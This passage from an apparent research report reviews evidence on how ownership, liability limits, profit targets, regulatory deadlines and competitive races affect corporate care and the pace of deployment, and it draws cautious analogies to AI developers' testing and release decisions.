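Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, and Steven Kaplan, a finance economist at the University of Chicago, doubt that short-termism does much harm to the economy. Kaplan points out that critics have been accusing American companies of it since about 1980. If the companies had been neglecting good investments all that time, their profits should have suffered by now, but profits have been high. Investors also pay high prices for companies whose profits are mostly many years away. Roe adds that the technology companies that spend the most on research are among the most valuable in the world.

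*Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* lists similar reasons for doubt. It cites Kaplan on the historically high ratio of share prices to earnings, and notes that companies' research spending rose from about $31 billion in 1980 to a record high. It also cites surveys in which companies demanded higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital justified.

Record research spending is weak evidence against short-sightedness, because spending grows with the economy and could still be too low. High share prices are better evidence that investors can think beyond the next quarter. But they don't show that managers do, because managers in Stein's model are short-sighted even though share prices are right on average.

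The sceptics' arguments and the company data conflict less than they seem to. If Terry's estimate is about right, the lost growth is far too small to notice in national figures for profits or research. But Kaplan's argument counts against much larger estimates, including the claim that earnings targets destroy more value than famous frauds did.

### From research budgets to release dates

None of these studies tested whether investors make companies release products too early. Most looked for signs that companies invest too little in the long term, which would usually delay new technology. Research that links earnings pressure to workplace injuries comes closer to the question because it measures harm.

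The same pressure from investors can slow a technology at one stage and speed it up at another. Suppose a product needs ten years of research, and the pressure permanently cuts the research budget by 4.4%. If the total cost stays the same, the research takes about five and a half months longer. If the company then skips a year of tests to start selling sooner, the product still comes out about six months earlier than it would have without the pressure. Someone who looked only at the research budget would wrongly conclude that investors had delayed the product.

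The studies of earnings targets suggest that an AI company about to miss its target would be more tempted to cut the staff who test its models than to postpone building a data centre. Testers' salaries reduce this year's profit, while the cost of a data centre the company owns is spread over several years. The company might also cut spending on rented computing power, which reduces profit immediately too, and this would slow development. The technology companies' willingness to bring sales forward is the executive survey's closest parallel to early release, although offering discounts to do so is much less serious than launching an untested product.

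An AI developer may feel little of this pressure if its investors care more about growth than earnings. A private developer might even deploy faster than a listed one, since the main result of Asker and colleagues is that private companies respond more strongly to new opportunities.

There is still little research on owners' time horizons and AI. In *Ownership, Corporate Ambidexterity, and AI Adoption*, Pak compares AI use at companies owned by private equity and hedge funds with AI use at companies whose investors are committed for longer. She argues that owners who insist on measurable performance may push companies to use AI to monitor and improve existing work rather than to develop something new, but her abstract doesn't report any results. Even if she is right, a company might adopt AI for monitoring sooner than for research, because the savings are easier to predict.

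The findings on cancer drugs apply most directly to the speed of deployment, because they show companies investing in whatever they can sell soonest. Drug companies do this by choosing which drugs to develop, since a regulator decides what each trial has to show. AI developers mostly decide for themselves how long to test a model, so a developer with the same preference could shorten the tests.

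## Natural experiments: ownership, liability, deadlines and rivalry

Private equity funds buy whole companies, mostly with borrowed money that the companies themselves have to repay, and usually sell them within three to seven years. The fund's managers typically keep 20% of any profit. Because they have so much to gain from a quick rise in value, these buyouts are a good test of whether impatient capital does harm. Two of the best studies of the effects of these buyouts have opposite results.

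### Deaths in nursing homes

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) follows 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the government insurance for older people, who entered American for-profit nursing homes between 2005 and 2016. Private equity funds bought 1,674 homes in 128 deals.

A simple comparison of death rates would mislead for two reasons. First, funds tend to buy large, urban homes with poor ratings, so Gupta and colleagues compared each home with itself before and after the purchase, and with other homes in the same region and year. Second, after a purchase, homes admitted fewer people with dementia and other conditions that are expensive to care for, so their death rates could have fallen even if the care got worse.

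The researchers used distance to account for the change in patients. Most people go to a nursing home near where they live, and each purchase changes which patients live close to a fund-owned home. Of the half of patients who lived relatively near a fund-owned home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of the other half. The two halves were almost identical in age, sex and illness, so if more of the first half died, the likely reason is the homes they went to.

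By this method, going to a fund-owned home raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the 90 days afterwards by about 2 percentage points, an 11% increase over the average of 18%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.6 to 3.3 points. It is wide despite the millions of patients because the two halves differed by only 20 points in how often they went to a fund-owned home, so an effect of 2 points on those who went would make a gap of only about 0.4 points between the halves' death rates.

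Without the distance method, the estimated increase was only 0.3 points. Gupta and colleagues think this is too low because the homes had begun to admit healthier patients. They apply the larger estimate to everyone in a fund-owned home and calculate that the purchases caused about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years. The smaller estimate would give about 3,500. The distance method measures the effect only on patients who pick a home because it is close, and these patients may be less able to look for a better one. However, a further analysis that tried to cover all patients gave a similar average effect.

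Changes inside the homes make the result more believable. Nursing assistants, who wash patients and help them move, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, who do the most medical work, and the proportional rise in deaths was smaller among the sickest patients than among healthier ones. Interest payments more than tripled.

The main objection is that funds may have bought homes that were about to get worse anyway. To check this, Gupta and colleagues reran their analysis as if each purchase had happened three years earlier, and found almost no effect on deaths before the real date. This makes a decline already under way unlikely, but it can't show what would happen if a fund bought the kind of home funds usually avoid. They also cite a study of five chains in Ohio that used a similar distance method and found little sign of worse care, although it didn't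 measure deaths. In two other studies they cite, fund-owned homes did as well as others or better during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Injuries at work

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that buyouts made workplaces safer. They compared the workplaces of listed American companies bought out between 1997 and 2007 with others of similar size in the same industry. The annual injury rate fell by 0.74 to 1 per 100 employees, or 11 to 15%, from the four years before the buyout to the four years after. The fall began in the second year after the buyout and lasted at least until the fourth.

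Government inspectors who arrived without warning also found fewer violations after buyouts, which suggests that the drop in reported injuries was at least partly real and not just a result of new owners discouraging workers from reporting them. The companies also do not seem to have just eliminated dangerous jobs, because they cut staff mostly in workplaces where injuries were already rare.

This design is weaker than the one for nursing homes because Cohn and colleagues had no variable like distance to separate the effect of the new owner from the fund's reasons for choosing the company. A fund might prefer companies with competent managers who were about to improve safety anyway, and a comparison with similar workplaces would then overstate the fund's effect.

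### Why the results differ

Workplace injuries cost an employer money, so a fund that wants to sell a company for more than it paid has a reason to prevent them. The company may pay fines, lose working days and train replacements, and an earlier study by Cohn and Wardlaw found that listed companies with more injuries tended to be worth less. Executives interviewed by Cohn and colleagues said that the new owners collected more information and watched operations more closely, and that reducing injuries was sometimes an explicit aim.

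A nursing home loses much less by giving poor care. Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, paid a fixed daily rate that didn't depend on quality, and patients and their families rarely responded to published ratings. The decline in ratings came mainly from homes that got an above-average share of their income from Medicare. The desire for profit can therefore protect factory workers but harm patients, depending on who pays for the harm.

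Competition for customers also seems to matter. Ashvin Gandhi, YoungJun Song and Prabhava Upadrashta, cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that private equity owners increased nursing staff at homes with many competitors and reduced it at those with few.

Another possible explanation is that the buyouts freed some companies from stock market pressure. Injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed and whose shareholders traded often. In a 2018 draft of *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety*, Cohn and colleagues found no fall in injuries after buyouts of companies that were already private. Private equity owners may be more patient than shareholders who watch every quarter but less patient than a family that plans to keep a nursing home for decades. But Cohn and colleagues call their conclusions about time horizons speculative, because companies with many analysts differ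 from others in many ways.

Both studies found worse outcomes where there was more debt. The decline in nursing-home quality was concentrated in homes with larger debts and other liabilities, and injuries fell less after buyouts that relied more on borrowing. The second result is less certain because Cohn and colleagues knew the debts of only some of the companies. Still, it suggests that how an investor pays for a purchase may matter as much as who the investor is.

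One takeover shows how debt can do this. In 2007 the Carlyle Group bought the nursing-home chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion, three quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and the homes had to start paying rent. A *Washington Post* investigation found that care got worse after that sale. The chain went bankrupt in 2018 because it couldn't pay its interest and rent. Carlyle had already taken out much of its money, so it had less to lose than an owner who still depended on the homes' future income.

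### A ruling that protected parent companies

Unlike a change in ownership, which affects many things at once, a court ruling can change what an owner stands to lose and nothing else. In the United States, a company that pollutes land can be made to pay for the clean-up even after closing the site. Many polluters are subsidiaries, owned by a larger parent company, and may go bankrupt before paying. Until 1998, federal courts disagreed about when the parent then had to pay. In some regions, it could be liable just for having the power to control the subsidiary, while in others it was usually liable only if it had abused the separation between the two companies, for example to commit fraud.

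The Supreme Court settled the question that year in *United States v. Bestfoods*, holding that ordinary supervision of a subsidiary doesn't make the parent liable. Parents in the stricter regions gained protection that parents elsewhere already had. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared pollution at the two groups of plants from 1994 to 2003, using the reports plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency for each toxic chemical. It also compared plants with the same parent, so a company-wide change could not explain the result.

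They report that toxic waste put into the ground rose by 5 to 9% at plants whose parents gained protection. Plants without a parent company, which the ruling did not affect, showed no clear change. A regional boom or a change in local attitudes should have affected both kinds of plant, so neither is likely to explain the rise. The rise came from subsidiaries with poor credit scores, which fits the theory, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary can't pay.

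The 5 to 9% is hard to interpret. More than four fifths of the records show no ground pollution, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one to each figure before taking logarithms. On this scale, a plant that goes from nothing to one pound of waste counts the same as a plant that goes from 10,000 pounds to 20,000. Akey and Appel then expressed the change as a percentage of the average logarithm. *Count (and count-like) data in finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) shows that estimates made by adding one before taking logarithms have no natural interpretation and can have the wrong sign. A replication study by Fitzgerald, Adema and Fiala finds that results from such methods often change under modest changes to the model.

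Some of Akey and Appel's other results avoid the problem because they concern only whether something happened. Among subsidiaries of listed companies, the chance that a plant put a given chemical into the ground rose by 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 4), compared with an average of 16%. Among all subsidiaries, the rise was only 0.8 points and could have been due to chance. The chance that a plant changed its equipment or processes to reduce pollution fell by 0.8 points (interval about 0.2 to 1.5), or about a sixth of the 5% average.

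The ruling therefore probably increased pollution, especially at listed companies, but the size of the increase is unclear. These intervals may also be too narrow, because the courts fall into only eleven regions, which left few independent groups to compare. However, the main results held up when Akey and Appel grouped plants by state instead.

Production and employment didn't rise noticeably. The parents seem to have saved money on pollution controls without making more goods or making them faster. The theory of limited liability predicts that protected owners will take less care and will also release products too early, but this ruling allowed a test of only the first prediction. The change was also small, because other laws still punished plants for careless waste disposal and parents in about half the sample were already protected. A company that could escape nearly all its liabilities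 might respond much more strongly.

### Injuries and profit forecasts

Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, examined whether pressure to meet profit forecasts makes workplaces less safe. Using records from the US workplace safety regulator, they found that injury rates were roughly 5 to 15% higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Those that just met or narrowly beat forecasts also gave employees more work and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

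This evidence is weaker than the rest because no court ruling or other outside event decided which companies just met their forecasts. A company with more orders than it expected may earn enough to reach its target and also have more accidents because its staff are rushed, in which case investors would not have caused the injuries. But if busy periods were the whole explanation, companies that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had even more injuries, and they had fewer. The difference was also larger where few workers belonged to unions, and where injury claims had less effect on the employer's insurance premiums. This makes sense if managers cut safety spending mainly when doing so has few consequences for the company.

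Terry studied how such targets affect research budgets. Caskey and Ozel's study measures harm to people, but it doesn't establish that the targets caused it.

### Drug reviews with a deadline

Companies can sometimes pay for faster decisions from a regulator. In 1992, after years of complaints that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed new medicines too slowly, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies began paying fees that the FDA used to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to finish 90% of ordinary reviews within 12 months, later reduced to 10, and 90% of urgent reviews within six. The law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and the agency negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal.

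The median time to approve an ordinary new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by Congress's General Accounting Office. But the fees brought both deadlines and money for more staff. Extra staff can shorten a review without making it less careful, while a deadline may force reviewers to decide before they are ready.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tried to measure the effect of the deadlines. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before a deadline, and that drugs approved in the last two months before it had more safety problems later.

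| Later problem | Odds compared with drugs approved at other times | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from sale for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs had such problems. The true effect on withdrawals could have been small or very large, and moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other could change the result.

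Three FDA staff members, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, objected on this ground in a letter to the journal. They wrote that the study had misclassified some drugs, and that the differences were no longer statistically significant in the agency's corrected data. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data, repeated the analysis and stood by their conclusion. The agency had better records but also an interest in defending its own decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a larger study that Carpenter published with other colleagues in 2012, again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems. This second study makes the result more credible, although one by an independent team would have been more convincing.

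A more basic difficulty is that drugs approved just before the deadline may be more likely to cause trouble however long their review took. Reviewers can approve an obviously safe and useful drug early, while one with worrying trial results may take them until the deadline. The deadline clearly changed when the agency made its decisions, but how much it worsened them is still uncertain.

Even if the deadlines did some harm, the fees may have saved lives overall. The General Accounting Office found that about 3.5% of drugs approved in the eight years after the law were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that faster access to medicines was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that withdrawn drugs did harm equivalent to at most 56,000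 years. The harm figure excludes side effects of drugs that stayed on sale, so the total harm from faster reviews could be higher. The estimated gain also depends on the paper's economic assumptions about how much patients benefited.

### The race to map proteins

In a race, a rival sets the deadline, as a regulator did in the drug studies. *Race to the Bottom* (Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, 2025) studies biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The scientist who publishes a structure first gets most of the credit, so a team that spends longer improving its work risks another team publishing first.

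The field has unusually good records. Scientists deposit each structure in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which lists when they collected the data, when they deposited the result, and several objective measures of its quality. Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would attract. Proteins with higher predicted attention drew more competing teams, which finished faster but produced lower-quality structures.

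Hill and Stein give two reasons to think that racing, rather than the difficulty of mapping the most promising proteins, lowered the quality of the work on them. First, harder proteins should take longer, but the teams finished these ones sooner. Second, difficulty should have lowered quality by a similar amount for scientists in large publicly funded programmes, who aimed to map many proteins and cared much less about publishing first. The link between a protein's promise and poor quality was much weaker for these scientists, as one would expect if racing was the cause.

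Nobody assigned scientists to the two groups at random, so the comparison is imperfect. The public programmes used standard methods on a large scale, and they may have picked proteins that suited those methods. Even so, this comparison matches the race models more closely than the other evidence does, because it measures both speed and quality in the same projects and compares scientists who were racing with others who mostly weren't.

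Winning also brought only a fairly modest advantage. In *Scooped!*, another study of the same database, Hill and Stein found that the losing team received about 45% of the combined citations to the two teams' papers. Scientists apparently hurried even though the loser got nearly half the credit. The race models predict even more haste where the loser gets less.

Both kinds of scientist depended on outside funding, but those in the public programmes had to produce many structures rather than publish each one before rivals did. A funder can therefore encourage careful work by changing what it rewards, without cutting the budget. This would be harder for a venture fund, because its return may depend on its company beating its rivals.

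### Applying the results to larger risks

None of these studies concerns a danger to civilization, which limits their use in three ways.

The researchers could measure an effect because deaths, injuries and spills happen often, both with and without the pressure they were studying. They couldn't do this for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Nor can we assume that the percentages would be the same. Private equity ownership raised deaths in nursing homes by 11%, but that doesn't mean it would raise a 3% chance of an AI disaster to 3.3%. The effect could be far larger if the owners bore almost none of the loss, or zero if they were frightened enough to stop.

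Fear for one's own life played little part in these cases. Understaffed nursing homes didn't put fund managers' lives at risk, and a poor protein structure didn't endanger the scientist who published it. So the studies can't show whether owners would slow down to avoid a disaster that might kill them too.

Most of the evidence is also about care rather than speed. Only the drug and protein studies measured how long anything took. The others show that owners can make a business more or less dangerous, but a dangerous business may still introduce new products slowly.

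In the table, confidence means confidence that the pressure caused the result in the setting studied.

| Study | Lever | Outcome | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Purchase by private equity | Deaths of patients | More harm | Fairly high |
| Buyouts of listed companies | Purchase by private equity | Injuries at work | Less harm | Moderate |
| Parent companies | Protection from a subsidiary's clean-up costs | Toxic waste in the ground | More harm, with no clear change in production | Moderate for the direction, low for the size |
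| Profit forecasts | Pressure to meet a target | Injuries at work | More harm | Low |
| Drug reviews | Deadlines agreed in return for company fees | Timing of approvals and later safety problems | More approvals just before the deadline, and possibly more harm | High for the timing, low to moderate for the harm |
| Protein structures | Competition to publish first | Time taken and quality | Faster and worse | Moderate to high |

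## Historical cases: leaded petrol, recombinant DNA, nuclear power, CFCs and solar geoengineering

None of the natural experiments involved a call to pause. The history of technology has many such calls, and people often draw the hopeful conclusion that a pause will hold if someone calls for it before investors have committed large sums.

The rule makes economic sense. Suppose a plant will be worth $3 billion when finished and costs $2.5 billion to build. Cancelling before construction starts gives up a profit of $0.5 billion. Once the owners have spent $1.5 billion, they need only another $1 billion to get a plant worth $3 billion, so cancelling gives up $2 billion. At a discount rate of 10%, the cost of a year's delay also rises, from about $50 million to about $200 million.

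Five well-known cases can show how money affected the pace of deployment. They can't establish the rule, but a few clear exceptions would show that it is incomplete.

### Leaded petrol

The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* dates the discovery of leaded petrol to December 9, 1921, when researchers at General Motors added tetraethyl lead to an engine's fuel and the engine ran more quietly and produced more power. Three companies controlled the money behind the product. General Motors had the patents, Standard Oil of New Jersey had a cheaper way to make tetraethyl lead, and the chemical company Du Pont, which owned about a third of General Motors, did much of the manufacturing. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive.

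That October, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died, and 80% of those affected had convulsions, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* counts at least 17 deaths among refinery workers in all. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol.

Public health scientists were more worried about the general public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. In May, Ethyl stopped selling the fuel, and on May 20 the US Public Health Service held a conference to decide what to do about it.

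The conference led to a committee of experts, who had about seven months to investigate. They examined 252 drivers and garage workers in Ohio, found no clear cases of lead poisoning from the fuel, and reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for banning it. They also warned that slower harm might appear later and asked for publicly funded research to look for it. Ethyl went back on sale that year, but the public research didn't happen. The companies paid for most of the research on leaded petrol over the next four decades, much of it by Robert Kehoe of the University of Cincinnati. *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that about 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

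Historians of leaded petrol mostly blame the owners. Rosner and Markowitz (1985) argue in *A 'gift of God'?* that officials and scientists were pressured to play down the danger to protect the car and petrochemical industries. An earlier US Bureau of Mines study shows how this could happen. General Motors paid for it under an agreement that let Ethyl approve the results before publication.

The owners' financial interests don't explain everything, though. The Public Health Service had no power to ban a fuel, and a test lasting a few months could not have found a disease that takes years to develop. Lead was also very cheap, since less than one part in a thousand was enough. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) argues that other additives would have worked and that executives who told the conference otherwise were not being honest. The main alternative,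 alcohol, had to make up a tenth or more of the fuel, and General Motors could not patent it. A different owner might still have chosen lead. Algeria, where the state owns the oil company, was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

Kovarik writes that fifty years passed before scientific or legal challenges had any influence. This is slightly too strong, because the companies stopped selling leaded petrol for about a year. They had already built plants and found customers, and the halt cost them money. Sales resumed because the committee asked whether the fuel had harmed anyone yet, and nobody with their own funding kept investigating.

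### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Almost all the money came from public grants, mainly from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The scientists themselves called for delay.

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the worry about recombinant DNA to 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, described her plan to put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching her summer course, telephoned her supervisor, Paul Berg, to object, and Mertz gave up the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had made the technique much easier. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop giving bacteria resistance to drugs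 they could not already resist, and to stop putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria.

Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. It lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The NIH turned these into formal guidelines in 1976. Researchers who ignored them could lose their grants, which gave a public funder direct control over the pace of the work in most American laboratories.

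Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents, read about the recombinant DNA technique in the *New York Times* in May 1974 and persuaded one of its inventors, Stanley Cohen, to patent it. Cohen and his co-inventor, Herbert Boyer, signed Berg's letter calling for a moratorium that summer, and Stanford applied for the patent in November, while the moratorium was still in force. Reimers told colleagues that other scientists might wonder about Stanford's motives for filing a patent while advising everyone else to go slowly. Cohen later argued that Stanford could use the patent to make companies follow the NIH rules, which did not bind private laboratories that took no public money.

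In April 1976 Boyer and a young venture capitalist, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech to make human hormones in bacteria. A venture fund put in $100,000, and a race to make insulin began. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with material that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach on February 4 but kept working with the clones for about a month before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

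The breach happened at a university that the rules covered, so public funding did not guarantee compliance. But the rules influenced even Genentech, which they only partly covered. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Boyer wanted to avoid this, so Genentech paid chemists to build an artificial gene, which the guidelines didn't restrict. Genentech produced human insulin in 1978, ahead of its rivals. Yi thinks a different team might have been first without Asilomar.

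The guidelines therefore changed how scientists developed insulin, but there is little sign that they delayed it. The moratorium was narrow and lasted seven months. Most scientists gave up very little by observing it and could have damaged their reputations by breaking it. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978. By then companies had an interest in looser rules, but biologists had also learned that bacteria couldn't correctly express most natural human genes, which made some of the feared accidents less likely. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to commercial interests.

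### Nuclear power

Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors in 1954, but the companies hesitated. According to Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of the industry, a 1957 government study estimated that a large accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the lack of insurance as a major obstacle to private investment.

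Congress removed the obstacle later in 1957 by limiting the industry's total liability for an accident to $560 million. Insurance would cover $60 million of this, and the government would pay the rest. The limit was 8% of the estimated property damage, and the insured part was less than 1%.

In the Supreme Court's 1978 decision upholding the limit, Chief Justice Warren Burger noted that utilities and their suppliers had told Congress of a "categorical unwillingness" to develop nuclear power without it. A lower court had found that Duke Power, the company in the case, would probably not finish two plants without the limit. Companies asking for protection have a reason to exaggerate their fear. The insurers' refusal is more convincing because it meant turning down premiums.

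The limit clearly brought in private owners, but it may not have brought reactors much sooner. Defenders of the law argued in court that without it the government would have developed nuclear power itself. Burger called this speculation and said it didn't affect the case, but it matters for how quickly reactors were deployed. Britain had already shown that a government could do this when it opened a state-owned nuclear power station in 1956.

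The clearest call for delay in those years came from trade unions, which sued to stop a reactor near Detroit after the government's safety advisers had raised doubts about it. The Supreme Court let construction go ahead in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but the accident did no known harm outside the plant.

Two decades after the liability limit, financing costs were slowing nuclear power. A reactor earns nothing until it opens, so interest is a large part of its cost. If a utility spends the average dollar five years before opening, interest adds 28% to the cost at 5% a year and 76% at 12%. American interest rates rose sharply in the 1970s, and the rate banks charged their best customers reached 21.5% in December 1980. Utilities cancelled about 100 reactors between 1972 and 1982. In 1983 a public power agency in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two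 reactors it had abandoned, then the largest default of its kind.

Lenders were afraid of losing their money rather than of radiation, though an accident could cause both. Three Mile Island, a reactor in Pennsylvania that partly melted down in 1979, harmed few people if any, but its owner lost the reactor and faced a clean-up costing about $1 billion. The liability limit didn't reduce these losses because it covered only claims by outsiders. Burger had written in 1978 that the utility might suffer the largest losses in an accident.

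The cancellations have at least two other explanations. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year before 1973 and then by less than half that rate, so utilities needed fewer plants of any kind. Licensing also became slower and more expensive. Cohen (1979) studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation in the hearings had a major effect on their costs. The licensing explanation is compatible with the financial one, because expensive capital gives opponents much more power. At 12% interest, delaying a nearly finished plant by three years raises its cost by about 40%.

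In France, by contrast, a state-owned utility borrowed with the government's backing and built more than 50 reactors from the 1970s to the 1990s, despite the same rise in interest rates. The comparison is imperfect because France also had little domestic coal or gas and gave local opponents fewer chances to intervene, but it suggests that private lenders slowed the American programme.

Congress had expected the government's cover to become unnecessary. Reactor owners have since taken over most of the cost by promising to contribute to a shared fund after any accident, but their liability is still limited. Congress has extended the limit to the end of 2065, according to an NRC fact sheet. Arceneaux and colleagues found that the worst accidents at American plants could cost about $6 billion to $57 billion outside the plant, and that the cost of some could exceed the available money.

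### CFCs

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind leaded petrol, also led the invention of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. They were a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. Du Pont became the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world market, and CFCs spread to air conditioning, foam and spray cans.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Rowland called for a ban. Du Pont replied that the theory was unproven, but promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting the ozone layer.

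The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Du Pont and other companies fought further limits, and around 1980, when new rules began to look unlikely, Du Pont cut back its search for substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 Du Pont announced its support for an international limit, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

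Du Pont reversed its position on CFCs in less than three weeks. On March 4, 1988, its chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On March 15, a large scientific panel reported that ozone had fallen over much of the Northern Hemisphere as well as Antarctica. On March 24, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The timing suggests that the evidence changed Du Pont's mind, since its commercial position can't have changed much in those three weeks. Its support for an international limit in 1986 is harder to explain by the evidence, because scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that Du Pont expected to profit from a limit. It was ahead of most rivals in developing substitutes, but few customers would pay their much higher price while CFCs were legal. An international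 limit would create a market for the substitutes. It would also apply to foreign producers, who could take customers from American companies if only the United States regulated CFCs.

Both explanations are probably right about different decisions. Substitutes made a limit acceptable to Du Pont, and the 1988 report made it hard for the company to keep selling CFCs after its public promise. CFCs were only about 2% of Du Pont's sales. A company that made only CFCs would have had much more to lose.

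Du Pont's opposition probably helped to delay strict controls by several years, although governments in Europe and Japan also resisted them. Its later support made the controls easier to pass. Its shareholders and products were much the same in both periods, but by 1986 the company could profit from regulation.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away from it, usually by putting fine particles in the upper atmosphere. It could work quickly, but it might also disrupt rainfall, and stopping it suddenly could cause rapid warming.

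Opponents called for a halt to solar geoengineering when it had attracted almost no commercial money. In 2022 hundreds of researchers began signing a proposal for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. They asked governments to ban outdoor experiments and, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), to end public funding for research. Opponents had already had some success in 2021, when Harvard cancelled the first test flight of its project before releasing anything.

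Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, was founded in March 2023, after the call. It is developing a reflective particle and aircraft-based systems to release it. The company has raised $75 million, including $60 million in a 2025 round led by the venture fund Lowercarbon Capital, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). The Agnelli family's investment company, Exor, also invested.

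The money has sped up development but has not so far led to large-scale deployment. In April 2026 Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, said the company would not test outdoors until there were rules for doing so (Infobae, *Geoingeniería solar*, 2026). The company had not yet revealed what its particle was made of, so outsiders could not easily check its promise of responsible development. Yedvab hopes governments will agree on international rules modelled on the Montreal Protocol (Hendrik, *Un startup israeliano-american spune că a creat o particulă*, 2026).

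Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, says Stardust wants governments as its customers. Waiting for rules is also good business for the company, because an unauthorized release could put off the only buyers it has. But its venture investors will eventually need to sell their shares, and they can't expect much of a return if governments never buy. They therefore have a reason to want rules that permit deployment, much as Du Pont had a reason to want rules banning CFCs.

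Make Sunsets, a smaller American start-up, released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022, and the Mexican government announced a ban the next year. The company kept launching balloons in the United States and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reports that it has 13 months of cash left. Lack of money didn't stop the company from starting, but it has limited the harm it can do, since its releases are far too small to affect the climate.

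Solar geoengineering is becoming more respectable. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit on it in Reykjavik organized by a philanthropic group. Heatmap News found them still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Worsening forecasts of global warming explain at least part of the new interest, and investors may be responding to those forecasts rather than causing the change. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that competition is another cause, because states and companies are pursuing the technology to gain a strategic edge.

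### Do early pauses hold better?

The table treats nuclear power as two cases, because its money was at very different stages in the 1950s and the 1970s.

| Case | Money committed when people called for delay | What happened | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | New plants and two years of sales | Sales stopped for about a year, then grew for decades | Tests too short to find slow harm; no agency able to ban the fuel |
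| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Public grants, almost no commercial money | Scientists kept a seven-month moratorium and then followed rules, with some breaches | The pause was narrow and cheap |
| Nuclear power, 1950s | Little private money | Companies went ahead once Congress limited their liability | The government wanted reactors and might have built them itself |
| Nuclear power, 1970s | Billions of dollars in unfinished plants | Utilities cancelled about 100 reactors | Slower growth in demand; costlier licensing |
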